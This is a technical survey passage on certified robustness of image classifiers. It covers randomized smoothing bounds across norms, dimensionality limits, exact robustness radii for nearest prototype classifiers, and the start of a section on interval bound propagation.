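| Euclidean radius | Best σ | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without attack | Maximum-norm radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% | 0.33/255 |
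| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% | 0.66/255 |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 19% | 57% | 1.3/255 |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% | 2.0/255 |

The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the lower bound p is only 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. Research on maximum-norm attacks often uses a budget of 8/255. Certifying that budget on ImageNet requires a Euclidean radius of 12.2, and so a σ of at least 3.2. That σ is more than three times the range of a colour value, and so much noise makes an image almost unrecognizable.

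### Matching the noise to the norm

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions would give similar guarantees in other norms. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) show in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* that the best noise has the shape of the norm's ball for the Euclidean norm, but not for the Manhattan or maximum norms.

The argument is easiest to follow for noise spread evenly over a region S of volume 1. Shifting S by a small step v moves part of it outside the original region, where the base classifier may give any label. The volume of that part is the length of v multiplied by the area of the shadow that S casts in the direction of v. The best region minimizes the largest value of this product over the steps available to the attacker.

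A Manhattan attacker does the most damage by moving along a single axis. In that direction, a cube of volume 1 casts a shadow of area 1, while a high-dimensional Euclidean ball of volume 1 casts one of about 1.65. When a shape shifts slightly, the volume it loses is about the length of the shift times the area of the shadow, so the cube is better. A maximum-norm attacker with budget s takes a diagonal step of Euclidean length s√d. The cube's shadow along the diagonal has area √d, so the cube loses a volume of about sd, while the ball loses about 1.65s√d. On CIFAR-10, where d = 3,072, these losses are about 3,072s and 91s. Cube-shaped noise is therefore the right choice against Manhattan attacks but a very bad one against maximum-norm attacks, even though the cube is a ball in the maximum norm.

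The optimal regions are Wulff crystals, named after the physicist George Wulff, who in 1901 proposed them as the shapes that minimize a crystal's surface energy. The Wulff crystal is a ball for the Euclidean norm and a cube for the Manhattan norm. For the maximum norm, it is a rhombus in two dimensions and a rhombic dodecahedron in three. In higher dimensions it becomes a complicated polytope that is hard to sample from, but a sphere approximates it to within a constant factor.

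Adding independent uniform noise between −λ and λ to each colour value gives a certificate in Manhattan distance. The noisy images fill a cube of side 2λ centred on the original image. Shifting the image by r along one axis moves a fraction r/(2λ) of the cube outside its original position, and splitting the same total r over several axes never moves more. If the winning label has probability p under the noise, that probability therefore drops by at most r/(2λ), so the label cannot change while r is below 2λ(p − 1/2).

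Yang and colleagues compared this with Laplace noise, the earlier choice for the Manhattan norm. The table gives certified accuracy at several Manhattan radii.

| Manhattan radius | ImageNet, uniform | ImageNet, Laplace | CIFAR-10, uniform | CIFAR-10, Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 48% | 70% | 61% |
| 1.0 | 49% | 40% | 59% | 39% |
| 2.0 | 42% | 26% | 43% | 16% |
| 3.0 | 33% | 19% | 27% | 7% |

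Other distributions with cube-shaped contours matched uniform noise but did not beat it. The theorem explains only part of these results, because it proves optimality only for inputs whose winning share p is barely above 1/2. At equal variance, the two formulas give uniform noise a larger Manhattan radius than Gaussian noise only when p is below about 0.93. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the uniform radius is 0.85, while the Gaussian radius, which also holds in the Manhattan norm, is 1.16. Yang and colleagues tuned the noise level separately for each distribution and radius, so the advantage they measured does not come from comparing certificates at one fixed vote share.

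For the Euclidean norm, the other ball-shaped distributions tested performed about as well as the Gaussian but no better. For the maximum norm, ball-shaped noise did better than noise shaped like a cube or a Manhattan diamond, as expected from the shadow calculation. Gaussian noise, with its Euclidean radius divided by √d, therefore remains the standard choice for the maximum norm.

Smoothing can also certify robustness to a limited number of changed pixels, whatever the size of each change. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, credit Lee and colleagues with a certificate of this kind that uses discrete noise. Levine and Feizi's version, randomized ablation, shows the base classifier a random selection of pixels and hides the rest. Changed pixels can affect a vote only if at least one of them is visible,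 so the winning share can fall by no more than the probability of that happening. Suppose the classifier sees 75 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image and p is 0.99. Eight changed pixels all stay hidden 54% of the time, so the winning share remains at least 0.53 and the label is safe. With nine, this lower bound falls just below 1/2, too low to certify the label. The Gaussian certificate of 1.16 does not cover even one pixel that switches from black to white, because that change has a Euclidean length of √3, or about 1.73.

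### Why independent noise fails for p above 2

In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) show that changing the noise cannot greatly improve certificates for the maximum norm if the noise is continuous, symmetric around zero, and independent and identically distributed across the d colour values, with variance σ². They also assume that the certificate uses only the vote shares p₁ and p₂ of the two leading labels.

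The proof uses a base classifier that looks only at the sum of all d values. The noise in the sum has standard deviation σ√d, because independent errors partly cancel. An attacker who adds ε to every value moves the sum by εd, and these shifts do not cancel. An ε of about σ/√d is therefore enough to move the sum by one standard deviation, and a few such steps change the winning label. How many steps the attacker needs depends on the vote shares, and Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity strays far from its mean, supplies an upper bound. Since the change has a p-norm of ε d^(1/p), the largest radius that anyone can certify satisfies

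r_p ≤ σ / (2√2 d^(1/2 − 1/p)) × (1/√(1 − p₁) + 1/√p₂),

provided that p₁ is at least 1/2.

For p = 2 the power of d disappears, and for the maximum norm it becomes √d, the same factor as in the converted Gaussian certificate. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, the maximum-norm limit is about 16/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2.3/255 on ImageNet. Both are about three times the radius that Gaussian noise certifies, so another distribution with the same variance could at most triple the radius at those vote shares. Uniform noise in a cube does much worse, since Kumar and colleagues show that its maximum-norm radius is at most 2√3σ/d, or 0.14/255 on CIFAR-10.

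A noise shape that classifiers tolerate unusually well could still help by raising the vote share. Kumar and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a family of distributions that runs from Laplace through Gaussian towards uniform, retraining the classifier for each. At a fixed variance, the shape made almost no difference to the vote share.

Blum and colleagues drop the assumption of independence. They consider any noise distribution that protects every possible base classifier whenever the gap between the two leading vote shares exceeds some value g. They then prove a lower bound on the noise energy, the expected squared Euclidean length of the noise η:

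E‖η‖₂² ≥ (ε² d^(2 − 2/p) / 800) × (1 − g)/g²,

where ε is the certified p-norm radius and p is at least 2.

The proof first shows that the noise must overlap heavily with a copy of itself shifted by any allowed step. Otherwise, a base classifier could easily tell the two apart and change its label. In one dimension, no interval as long as the step can therefore contain more than a share g of the noise, so the noise has to spread out. In d dimensions, Blum and colleagues find at least d/2 mutually perpendicular directions that point towards corners of a cube. The maximum-norm attacker can take a long Euclidean step in each direction, so the noise has to spread widely in all of them, and its energies in these directions add up by Pythagoras' theorem.

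For a maximum-norm radius of 8/255 and a gap of 0.5, the bound requires an average noise level per colour value of at least 0.087 on CIFAR-10 and 0.61 on ImageNet. Gaussian noise, the known method, would need 2.6 and 18, about 30 times as much. Blum and colleagues say they did not try to optimize the bound's constants. The bound shows that four times as many colour values require twice as much noise in each, but it does not prove that 8/255 is out of reach on images of today's size.

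The method works well at small radii on small images. Blum and colleagues certified 62.6% of CIFAR-10 test images at a maximum-norm radius of 2/255, with an ordinary accuracy of 78.8%. They trained the network against Euclidean attacks of size 0.435, which is 2/255 multiplied by √d, and converted the Euclidean certificate from Gaussian smoothing to the maximum norm. Their result matched or exceeded every earlier certified result they list at that radius, including those from methods designed for the maximum norm. But their σ was 0.12, which limits the radius to about 2.1/255 if they drew the usual 100,000 samples. They could not have certified any image at 8/255 with the same network.

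### Whether more pixels allow more noise

The proofs by Kumar and by Blum relate the radius to the noise level but don't determine how much noise a classifier can tolerate. Cohen and colleagues argue that classifiers can tolerate more noise on larger images. If a photograph grows from 56 × 56 to 224 × 224 pixels, each old pixel becomes 16 new ones, and averaging those 16 divides the noise by four. A classifier could then handle four times the σ with the same vote share. Its Euclidean radius and √d would both quadruple, so the maximum-norm radius would stay the same.

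Experiments on resized images support this. Blum and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 48 × 48 and 64 × 64 pixels, raised σ in proportion to √d, and obtained similar curves of certified accuracy against maximum-norm radius. Kumar and colleagues shrank the images instead and kept σ at 0.12. The classifier was so much more accurate on noisy images at higher resolutions that the certified radius grew with resolution even for p above 2.

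If all the extra pixels in a higher-resolution image only repeated information, smoothing could avoid the curse of dimensionality. Kumar and colleagues consider this case artificial, because people use high-resolution images for tasks that they could not do at low resolution. They found no substantial increase in the Euclidean radius at a fixed σ from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, so the maximum-norm radius fell almost as fast as 1/√d, by a factor of up to seven. The curse therefore depends on this empirical finding as well as on the theorem.

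Yang and colleagues try to include accuracy in the theorem itself. They call a smoothing scheme useful only if, for any two inputs at distance 1 or more, some base classifier can still tell them apart after smoothing. Under that condition, the certified radius in the p-norm is at most of order d^(1/p − 1/2) for p above 2, and at most a constant for p up to 2. Gaussian noise achieves these rates. The proof treats smoothing as a map from inputs to probability distributions and applies a classical result about which spaces can fit into others without much distortion. The proof also covers noise that changes from one input to the next, which Kumar and colleagues had recommended.

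Yang and colleagues' condition is demanding in the maximum norm, although they describe it as very mild. Two images that differ in a single colour value, 0 in one and 1 in the other, are at maximum-norm distance 1, so a useful scheme has to keep them distinguishable. A photograph classifier doesn't need to tell such images apart. If it only had to separate images that differ in many pixels, σ could grow with √d, as in the resizing argument. The theorem is therefore strongest for tasks where single coordinates matter.

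### A Euclidean limit that seems to shrink with dimension

*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) counts a 2021 paper by Wu and colleagues among the proofs of the curse of dimensionality. Wu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the Euclidean radius itself, with a factor of order 1/√d. This appears to contradict the Gaussian formula, which does not contain d.

The two agree because the limit has another term, which is roughly the radius of the ball around the origin that contains a given share of the noise's probability mass. For Gaussian noise this radius is close to σ√d, so with σ = 0.5 it is about 28 on CIFAR-10 and 194 on ImageNet. Multiplying the radius by 1/√d leaves a constant multiple of σ.

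The factor arises because a noise vector of length L that points in a random direction extends only about L/√d along any fixed direction, and the worst-case flat boundary is sensitive to only one direction. If the total length of the noise stayed the same as the images grew, the certified radius would shrink as 1/√d. Gaussian smoothing with a fixed σ avoids this because it adds independent noise to every colour value, so the total length grows with √d.

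### Certificates that use more than one vote share

The limits above apply to certificates that use only the vote shares under a single noise distribution. The worst-case classifier with a flat boundary may be very different from the network being certified, and more measurements of the network can rule it out.

Li and colleagues take a second sample from a different distribution, for example the same noise cut off beyond a certain length T. Suppose the base classifier is right on every copy whose noise is shorter than T. A classifier with a flat boundary close enough to fit the first vote would get some of those copies wrong, so it does not fit the second vote. The worst classifier that fits both votes is less vulnerable to perturbation, so the certified radius grows. In the ideal case, where the second distribution covers exactly the region in which the base classifier returns one of two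 labels, the certified radius equals the smoothed classifier's true robust radius.

With ordinary Gaussian noise, the second sample adds little because nearly all of the noise's mass lies in a thin shell. On ImageNet, the squared length of a noise vector varies by only about 0.4% from sample to sample. Li and colleagues therefore use a generalized Gaussian, whose density includes an extra factor ‖η‖₂^(−2k) that shifts noise towards the centre, and they widen it to keep the average squared length the same. With their ImageNet setting of k = d/2 − 4, the squared length varies by about 50%, so many samples fall well inside the ordinary Gaussian's shell.

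They prove that, for large enough d, this noise certifies a Euclidean radius of at least 0.02σ√d. The corresponding maximum-norm radius is 0.02σ for any image size. For σ = 0.5 that is 2.6/255, compared with 0.76/255 for the earlier Gaussian example on ImageNet. They also prove that ordinary Gaussian noise cannot give a certificate of order √d under the same assumption.

The theorem assumes that the base classifier makes no errors on the shorter noise, except on a set of probability zero. Li and colleagues found that this may be true of a well-trained ImageNet classifier for a significant portion of inputs, but a finite sample can never confirm it. Once they allow for sampling error, the growth with √d quickly levels off, so escaping the curse of dimensionality remains a theoretical possibility. For the same noise, double sampling still certified larger radii than the standard method on MNIST,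 CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the advantage increased with the number of samples.

Higher-order smoothing measures how fast the vote share changes at the input. For a given vote share p, the flat boundary produces the steepest possible slope, so a gentler measured slope rules out that boundary and allows a larger radius. This assumes nothing new about the network, but estimating the slope takes many samples. Li and colleagues found the improvement relatively marginal. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* mentions a method by Dvijotham and colleagues that computes many statistics of the base classifier and is about 100 times slower than a certificate from the vote share alone.

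*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses a different kind of information, the Lipschitz continuity of the classifier, to derive a new certified radius, which it combines with more efficient confidence intervals for the vote shares. The paper concludes that smoothness near the input is crucial for tighter certificates. This brings back part of the problem that smoothing was meant to avoid, because certification now requires establishing a property of the network itself.

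### Smoothing in parts and with unequal noise

Dual smoothing splits an image into two smaller ones, for instance by taking alternate pixels, and smooths a separate classifier on each. The final label is the one with the largest sum of vote shares. Take two labels, and let the attacker move the halves by Euclidean distances a and b. The Gaussian formula applies to each half, and the sum of the two winning shares stays above 1 as long as

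a + b < σ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are now the winning label's shares on the two halves. For a change of total length r, the sum a + b is at most √2 r, so the certified radius is the right-hand side divided by √2.

If both vote shares are 99% and σ is 0.5, the radius is 1.64 instead of 1.16, and the maximum-norm radius on CIFAR-10 rises from 5.35/255 to 7.6/255. But each classifier sees only half the pixels, so its vote share will usually be lower. If the whole image has a vote share of 99%, splitting gives a larger radius only if both halves stay above 95%. The method therefore relies on neighbouring pixels carrying largely the same information. Even then, the radius grows by a factor of √2 at most, and the maximum-norm radius still shrinks as 1/√d.

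Anisotropic smoothing gives each colour value its own noise level σᵢ. Dividing every coordinate by its σᵢ turns this into the standard Gaussian case, so the certificate covers all changes with

Σ (δᵢ/σᵢ)² < Φ⁻¹(p)².

This region is an ellipsoid, longest in the directions with the most noise. It suits images in which some pixels matter little, such as a blank border, because strong noise there changes few votes.

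The ellipsoid can have a much larger volume than the ball, but it increases the certified maximum-norm radius only modestly. The largest cube inside it has a half-width of Φ⁻¹(p)/√(Σ 1/σᵢ²), where p is the vote share, and the coordinates with the least noise contribute the most to that sum. If half the colour values were irrelevant and could take unlimited noise, the radius would grow by a factor of only √2. For a fixed total noise variance and a fixed p, equal noise gives the largest cube, so any gain has to come from a higher p.

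If the algorithm chooses the noise levels separately for every image, an altered image might receive different levels from the original. The Gaussian proof assumes both images receive the same levels, so a valid certificate needs an additional rule that keeps the noise the same throughout the certified region.

### The maximum norm in recent work

Papers from 2026 still rely on methods from 2020 for the maximum norm. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) proposes a faster way to certify but computes its maximum-norm radii with the formulas of Yang and colleagues. It describes those radii as inherently small because of the theoretical limits. In its survey of related work, *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) still presents the converted Gaussian certificate as the state-of-the-art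 smoothing result in this norm, citing the 2020 paper and reporting no new comparison.

The conversion weakens the guarantee far less when an input has few coordinates. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) certifies classifiers of network traffic in the Euclidean norm, while its threat model allows a change of 0.05 in each of a specified set of features. Covering all such changes requires a Euclidean radius of 0.05 times the square root of the number of features. That square root would be 5 for 25 features, compared with 388 for an ImageNet image. On one of the paper's three datasets, 65% of samples were both correctly classified and certified at the required radius, and results on the other two were comparable. The paper attributes the shortfall mainly to the base model's instability under noise rather than to the change of norm.

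## Exact computation for nearest prototype classifiers

Randomized smoothing works with any base classifier, but its certified radius is only a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input that gets a different label. Nearest prototype classifiers are simple enough that researchers can sometimes compute this distance exactly. Such a classifier stores labelled reference points, or prototypes, and gives each input the label of the closest one. For images, a prototype is a list of pixel values that training adjusts. A nearest neighbour classifier is the special case that uses every training image as a prototype.

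A nearest prototype classifier uses one norm to find the closest prototype, and a second norm, which may be different, limits the attacker's perturbation. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, Voráček and Hein (2022) work out how hard the exact radius is to compute for all nine pairings of the Manhattan, Euclidean and maximum norms.

### Half the gap between two distances

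When the classifier and the attacker use the same distance, a certificate follows from the triangle inequality, which states that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. Suppose an input lies at distance a from the nearest prototype of its own class and at a larger distance b from the nearest prototype of any other class. Moving the input by r can raise the smaller distance to at most a + r and lower the larger one to no less than b − r. The label therefore stays the same as long as a + r is less than b − r, which means

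r < (b − a)/2.

*Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms* (Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann, 2020) proved this bound for every norm and also for seminorms, which can give some non-zero changes a length of zero. The classifier has already computed both distances, so the certificate takes almost no extra computation. The paper certified the whole CIFAR-10 test set in less time than the 15 seconds randomized smoothing needs for one image. Voráček and Hein showed that the proof needs only the triangle inequality, so it also covers distances that do not come from a norm on pixels, such as the perceptual distance LPIPS.

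With Euclidean distances, the bound is exact for an input on the line segment between the two prototypes, but it can be much too small elsewhere. Suppose the input is at 0 on a number line, with its own prototype at 1 and the other at 2. The label changes at 1.5, but the bound, half the gap, is only 0.5. Voráček and Hein use the same example but misprint the half-gap as 1.

### Euclidean distances against any attacker

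If the classifier uses Euclidean distance, the exact radius for two prototypes has a simple formula, whatever norm limits the attacker. Let z be the input, w the prototype of its own class and v the other prototype. After a change δ, the input is still closer to w if ‖z + δ − w‖₂² is less than ‖z + δ − v‖₂². Expanding both sides produces the term ‖δ‖₂² on each, and these cancel, which leaves

2 δ·(v − w) < ‖z − v‖₂² − ‖z − w‖₂².

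The left side is linear in δ, so the boundary is a hyperplane, a flat surface halfway between the prototypes. As in the margin certificate, the dual norm gives the most that an attacker can add to the left side. The exact radius against a q-norm attacker is therefore

r = (‖z − v‖₂² − ‖z − w‖₂²) / (2‖v − w‖_q*),

where q* is the dual of q. The numerator contains Euclidean distances because the classifier uses them, and only the denominator depends on the attacker.

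If w = (0, 0), v = (4, 3) and z = (1, 0), the squared distances from z to w and v are 1 and 18, so the numerator is 17. The prototypes differ by (4, 3), which has a largest entry of 4, a Euclidean length of 5 and an absolute sum of 7.

| Attacker's norm | Dual norm of (4, 3) | Exact radius | Where the shortest attack ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan | 4 | 17/8 = 2.125 | (3.125, 0) |
| Euclidean | 5 | 17/10 = 1.7 | (2.36, 1.02) |
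| Maximum | 7 | 17/14 ≈ 1.21 | (2.21, 1.21) |

Half the gap would certify a Euclidean radius of only 1.62. Because b² − a² equals (b − a)(b + a), the exact Euclidean radius is half the gap multiplied by (a + b)/‖v − w‖₂. This factor is never below 1 and is large when the input is far from both prototypes compared with the distance between them, which is common for images. On the MNIST digits, Voráček and Hein's classifier had a mean half-gap of 0.39, while a bound based on the hyperplanes averaged 1.86.

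The squares also cancel for some learned distances. Saralajew and colleagues discuss classifiers that multiply the difference between input and prototype by a matrix Q before taking its Euclidean length, as Mahalanobis distance does. They warn that a large radius in this learned distance does not imply robustness in a p-norm. If all prototypes share Q, however, the boundary between two of them is still a hyperplane, and we can compute the exact p-norm radius by using the learned distances in the numerator and replacing v − w in the denominator with QᵀQ(v − w).

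### Several prototypes per class

With more prototypes, crossing one hyperplane may not change the label. The attacker has to reach a point that is closer to some wrong prototype than to every prototype of the correct class. If we add a prototype at (4, 0) to the example, with the same label as (0, 0), the Euclidean attack that ended at (2.36, 1.02) fails because the new prototype is closest to that point. The shortest successful attack now ends at (2, 1.5), which is at distance 2.5 from all three prototypes, so the radius rises from 1.70 to 1.80.

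Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019) gave the first algorithm for the general problem with Euclidean distances in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*. For each training image of a wrong class, they find the smallest change that brings the input at least as close to that image as to every image of the correct class. Each comparison with an image of the correct class gives one linear inequality, and together the inequalities define a convex region with flat faces. Finding the point in this region nearest to the input is a quadratic program for a Euclidean attacker and a linear program for the other two attackers, and standard methods can solve both. The exact radius is the size of the smallest change found across all training images of a wrong class.

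Earlier researchers assumed that the shortest attack moves an image straight toward a training image of another class. On 100 MNIST digits, such attacks needed an average Euclidean change of 1.85, while the true minimum was 1.49. For classifiers that take a vote among the k nearest images, the number of cases grows exponentially with k, so Wang and colleagues computed only bounds on the minimum change. In a test with the digits 0 and 8, the average lower and upper bounds were 2.27 and 2.49 for k = 1, but 2.18 and 3.79 for k = 9.

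When there are many prototypes, a lower bound on the radius is also quick to compute. For each wrong prototype, the attacker has to cross the hyperplanes separating it from every prototype of the correct class, so the required distance is at least the largest of the corresponding two-prototype radii. The smallest of these values over all wrong prototypes is the lower bound. Voráček and Hein use it to skip most of the optimization problems. Their MNIST classifier has 4,000 prototypes, so each digit could require 3,600 quadratic programs, but on average fewer than two were necessary. Computing the exact Euclidean radius took half a second per digit.

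### Which pairings allow exact computation

The table gives Voráček and Hein's results for all nine pairings. The entry before each slash is for two prototypes and pixel values of any size. Computing time in this case grows in proportion to the expression shown, where d is the number of pixel values. The entry after the slash is for many prototypes and pixel values between 0 and 1. "Polynomial" means that computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem would also solve many other problems that have no known fast algorithm.

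| Norm used to classify | Manhattan attacker | Euclidean attacker | Maximum-norm attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan | NP-hard / NP-hard | NP-hard / NP-hard | d log d / polynomial |
| Euclidean | d / polynomial | d / polynomial | d / polynomial |
| Maximum | d / NP-hard | d log d / NP-hard | d / NP-hard |

Exact computation is tractable for Euclidean classifiers against all three attackers because the points closer to a given wrong-class prototype than to any correct-class prototype form a convex region. The attacker's norm only changes how we measure the distance to that region.

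With Manhattan distances, the difficulty arises even for two prototypes. Suppose one coordinate of the input is 0, while the correct prototype has 10 there and the wrong one 11. Raising the coordinate from 0 to 10 brings the input closer to both prototypes by the same amount, so the attacker gains nothing. Only the step from 10 to 11 helps, and going past 11 adds nothing. Each coordinate therefore needs a certain change to yield a certain benefit, and the attacker has to choose which coordinates to change within a limit on the size of the whole perturbation. This is the knapsack problem, a standard NP-hard problem, and Voráček and Hein prove that every knapsack problem can be written in this form.

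A maximum-norm attacker does not have to choose which coordinates to change, because changing one leaves the full budget for the others. The best plan is to move each coordinate towards its value in the wrong prototype until it reaches that value or the budget runs out. Each unit of movement reduces the distance to the wrong prototype by one and the distance to any other prototype by at most one. The same plan is therefore best against all the prototypes of the correct class at once, which makes the exact radius easy to compute.

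With maximum-norm distances, exact computation is easy for two prototypes but hard for many. The maximum norm counts only the largest coordinate difference, so an image is far from a prototype when at least one pixel differs by a large amount. A successful attack may therefore have to satisfy many conditions at once, such as "pixel 1 is white, or pixel 5 is black, or pixel 7 is white". Voráček and Hein show how to turn any problem of this kind, known as 3-SAT, into a set of prototypes. Even deciding whether any valid image gets the wrong label is therefore NP-hard, so the problem is hard whichever norm limits the attacker.

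These hardness results concern the worst case, and real digits can be much easier. Voráček and Hein certified 78.7% accuracy for their maximum-norm classifier at a maximum-norm radius of 0.3, and their attacks left 78.9% of the digits correctly classified, so the exact robust accuracy lies between the two. They also used better bounds to raise the certified accuracy of an earlier classifier by Saralajew and colleagues from 79.4% to 80.8%, and a stronger attack to lower its upper limit from 83.6% to 81.0%.

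### Limits on pixel values

The two-prototype formula assumes that the attacker can set pixels to any value, but pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. The shortest unrestricted attack may require darkening a pixel that is already black. Excluding such changes can lengthen the shortest attack but never shorten it, so the certified radius can grow.

For a maximum-norm attacker, the denominator of the formula contains the sum of the absolute differences between the two prototypes. If half of this sum comes from pixels that cannot move in the required direction, the radius at least doubles. A Manhattan attacker would do best to put the whole change into the pixel where the prototypes differ most, but no pixel can change by more than 1. For Voráček and Hein's MNIST classifier, the mean Manhattan radius is at least 11.8, so a change of that size must involve at least 12 pixels.

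The pixel limits had a smaller effect on the Euclidean radius, raising the mean lower bound from 1.86 to 1.96, close to the exact mean of 1.99. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Saralajew and colleagues had used these limits.

### Results on MNIST

Voráček and Hein trained their Euclidean classifier to increase the certified radii of the training digits. They capped the radius counted for each digit so that a few very safe digits could not make up for many vulnerable ones. The table compares this classifier with two others on the MNIST test set. The robust accuracies are exact, so a successful attack exists for every digit not counted as robust.

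| Euclidean classifier | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy at radius 1.58 | Robust accuracy at radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voráček and Hein | 97.3% | 73.0% | 56.1% |
| Saralajew and colleagues | 95.8% | 67.1% | 53.5% |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 47.3% | 23.7% |

Saralajew and colleagues used the half-gap bound to certify their classifier and reported a certified accuracy of 34.4% at radius 1.58. Voráček and Hein's exact computation for the same classifier gave 67.1%, so the earlier bound had missed almost half of its true robust accuracy. A low certified accuracy can therefore result from a loose bound or a fragile classifier.

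The exact robust accuracy of neural networks is usually unknown, which complicates comparing them with nearest prototype classifiers. The best deterministic network in Voráček and Hein's comparison had a certified accuracy of 62.8% at radius 1.58, well below the 73.0% of their prototype classifier. But attacks left 81.9% of the network's answers correct, so it may be the more robust of the two. Randomized smoothing with σ = 0.5 certified 81.8% at radius 1.5, against 75.5% for the prototype classifier. It certified nothing at radius 2, because with the usual 100,000 samples its certified radius cannot exceed 3.8σ, or 1.9. Raising σ to 1 gave a certified accuracy of 44.9% at radius 2.

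Since Euclidean classifiers are tractable against all three attackers, Voráček and Hein could also compute exact robustness to the union of the three threat models. They allowed any change with a Manhattan norm of at most 1, a Euclidean norm of at most 0.3 or a maximum norm of at most 0.1. Robust accuracy was 96.2%, 95.6% and 85.8% for the separate balls, and 85.8% for their union. A neural network that Croce and Hein had earlier trained specifically for robustness in several norms had a certified accuracy of 79.2% for the union, although attacks did not reduce its measured accuracy below 87.6%.

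The union figure equals the maximum-norm figure because the maximum-norm ball was by far the hardest to withstand. The classifier's mean Euclidean radius is about 12 times its mean maximum-norm radius, and its mean Manhattan radius is more than 70 times its mean maximum-norm radius. A digit that barely withstands a maximum-norm change of 0.1 would therefore typically have a Euclidean radius of about 1.2 and a Manhattan radius of about 7, far above the radii of 0.3 and 1 used in this test. Much larger Euclidean or Manhattan balls could make the union harder to withstand than any single ball.

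Classifying with the attacker's norm seems to improve certified accuracy. Voráček and Hein's maximum-norm classifier had a certified accuracy of 91.2% at a maximum-norm radius of 0.1, compared with 85.8% for their Euclidean classifier, although it was less accurate than the Euclidean one on unaltered digits, at 94.7%. The two also had different training objectives, so the choice of distance may not explain the whole difference. Maximum-norm networks did better still, with certified accuracies of about 93% at the larger radius of 0.3.

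### Colour photographs and learned features

Pixel distances work much less well for photographs. On CIFAR-10, without any attack, the Euclidean classifier of Saralajew and colleagues was 48.6% accurate and Voráček and Hein's was 49.2% accurate. At a Euclidean radius of 36/255, Voráček and Hein's classifier had an exact robust accuracy of 41.9%, so it kept 85% of its correct answers. The best deterministic network in the comparison was 77.4% accurate without an attack and had a certified accuracy of 60.7% at that radius, so it kept 78%. The prototype classifier is less accurate mainly because Euclidean distance between pixels is a poor guide to what a photograph shows.

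A more flexible distance can improve both accuracy and certified robustness. Saralajew and colleagues tested a version in which each prototype is a flat subspace instead of a point, and the distance is measured from the image to the nearest point of the subspace. Variation along the subspace therefore does not add to the distance. With one 100-dimensional subspace per class, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 59.5%. Certified accuracy at 36/255 rose from 38.1% to 44.0%, using the half-gap bound for both versions.

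Other researchers have moved the prototypes into the feature space of a neural network. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019) proposed a certificate for nearest neighbour classification on features from a network with a known Lipschitz constant. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, state the principle as a theorem: if the label cannot change within distance ε in feature space and the network has Lipschitz constant L, the label cannot change within ε/L of the original image. Reducing L does not necessarily enlarge this radius, because it also pulls the features closer together, which shrinks ε.

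Khan and colleagues do not obtain a certificate in practice. Their training penalizes the network when random noise moves the features too far, which does not guarantee a Lipschitz constant L in every direction. They therefore report accuracy under attack, about 52.9% on MNIST for a multi-step maximum-norm attack of size 0.20. Their theorem, as they apply it, uses Euclidean distance for both images and features. Even with a guaranteed L, covering every such attack on a 784-pixel digit through the general conversion between norms would require a Euclidean radius of 5.6. They also set ε to half the gap between feature distances, although the hyperplane formula would usually give a larger value.

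The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack is also wide in *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations* (2024). For a group of its models that use squared distances, certified accuracy at radius 1.58 was at most 0.2%, while accuracy under attack ranged from 31% to 56%. This gap could come from loose bounds or weak attacks, but the increase from 34.4% to 67.1% on MNIST shows how much robustness a loose bound can miss.

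The half-gap bound also applies if the prototypes move instead of the input. Saralajew and colleagues define their margin as the distance that every prototype could move without changing the label. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) addresses attacks on the data behind the prototypes. Its classifier compares an image's features with those of a few labelled examples and with text descriptions of the classes, and the attacker may replace up to a stated number of the examples. For each class, the classifier discards the largest and smallest distances to the examples and averages the rest, which limits the effect of any replacements. Its certified accuracy on a collection of ImageNet photographs was 92% against an attacker who could replace three examples. The certificate is stated as a number of replaced examples, so it needs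 no norm on pixels, but it does not cover changes to the image being classified.

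## Training experiments with neural networks certified in one norm or several

Exact radii can be computed for nearest prototype classifiers, but these classifiers label only about half of the CIFAR-10 images correctly. Neural networks are more accurate but much harder to certify. The available methods usually can't prove that an ordinarily trained network is robust at useful radii, so researchers train the network, or design its layers, to suit a particular method of proof. Most of these methods work better for one norm than for the others.

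### Interval bound propagation and the maximum norm

Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper limit for every unit in a network, over all the images an attacker could produce. It starts with the pixels, which a maximum-norm attacker with budget ε can move anywhere between x − ε and x + ε, and works forward one layer at a time. Let c be the midpoints of the intervals entering a layer and r their half-widths. If the layer computes Wx + b, the intervals leaving it have

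midpoints Wc + b and half-widths |W|r,

where |W| is the matrix W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The most common activation function, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero, so we apply it to both ends of each interval. The proof succeeds if the lower limit of the predicted class's score is above the upper limit of every other score.

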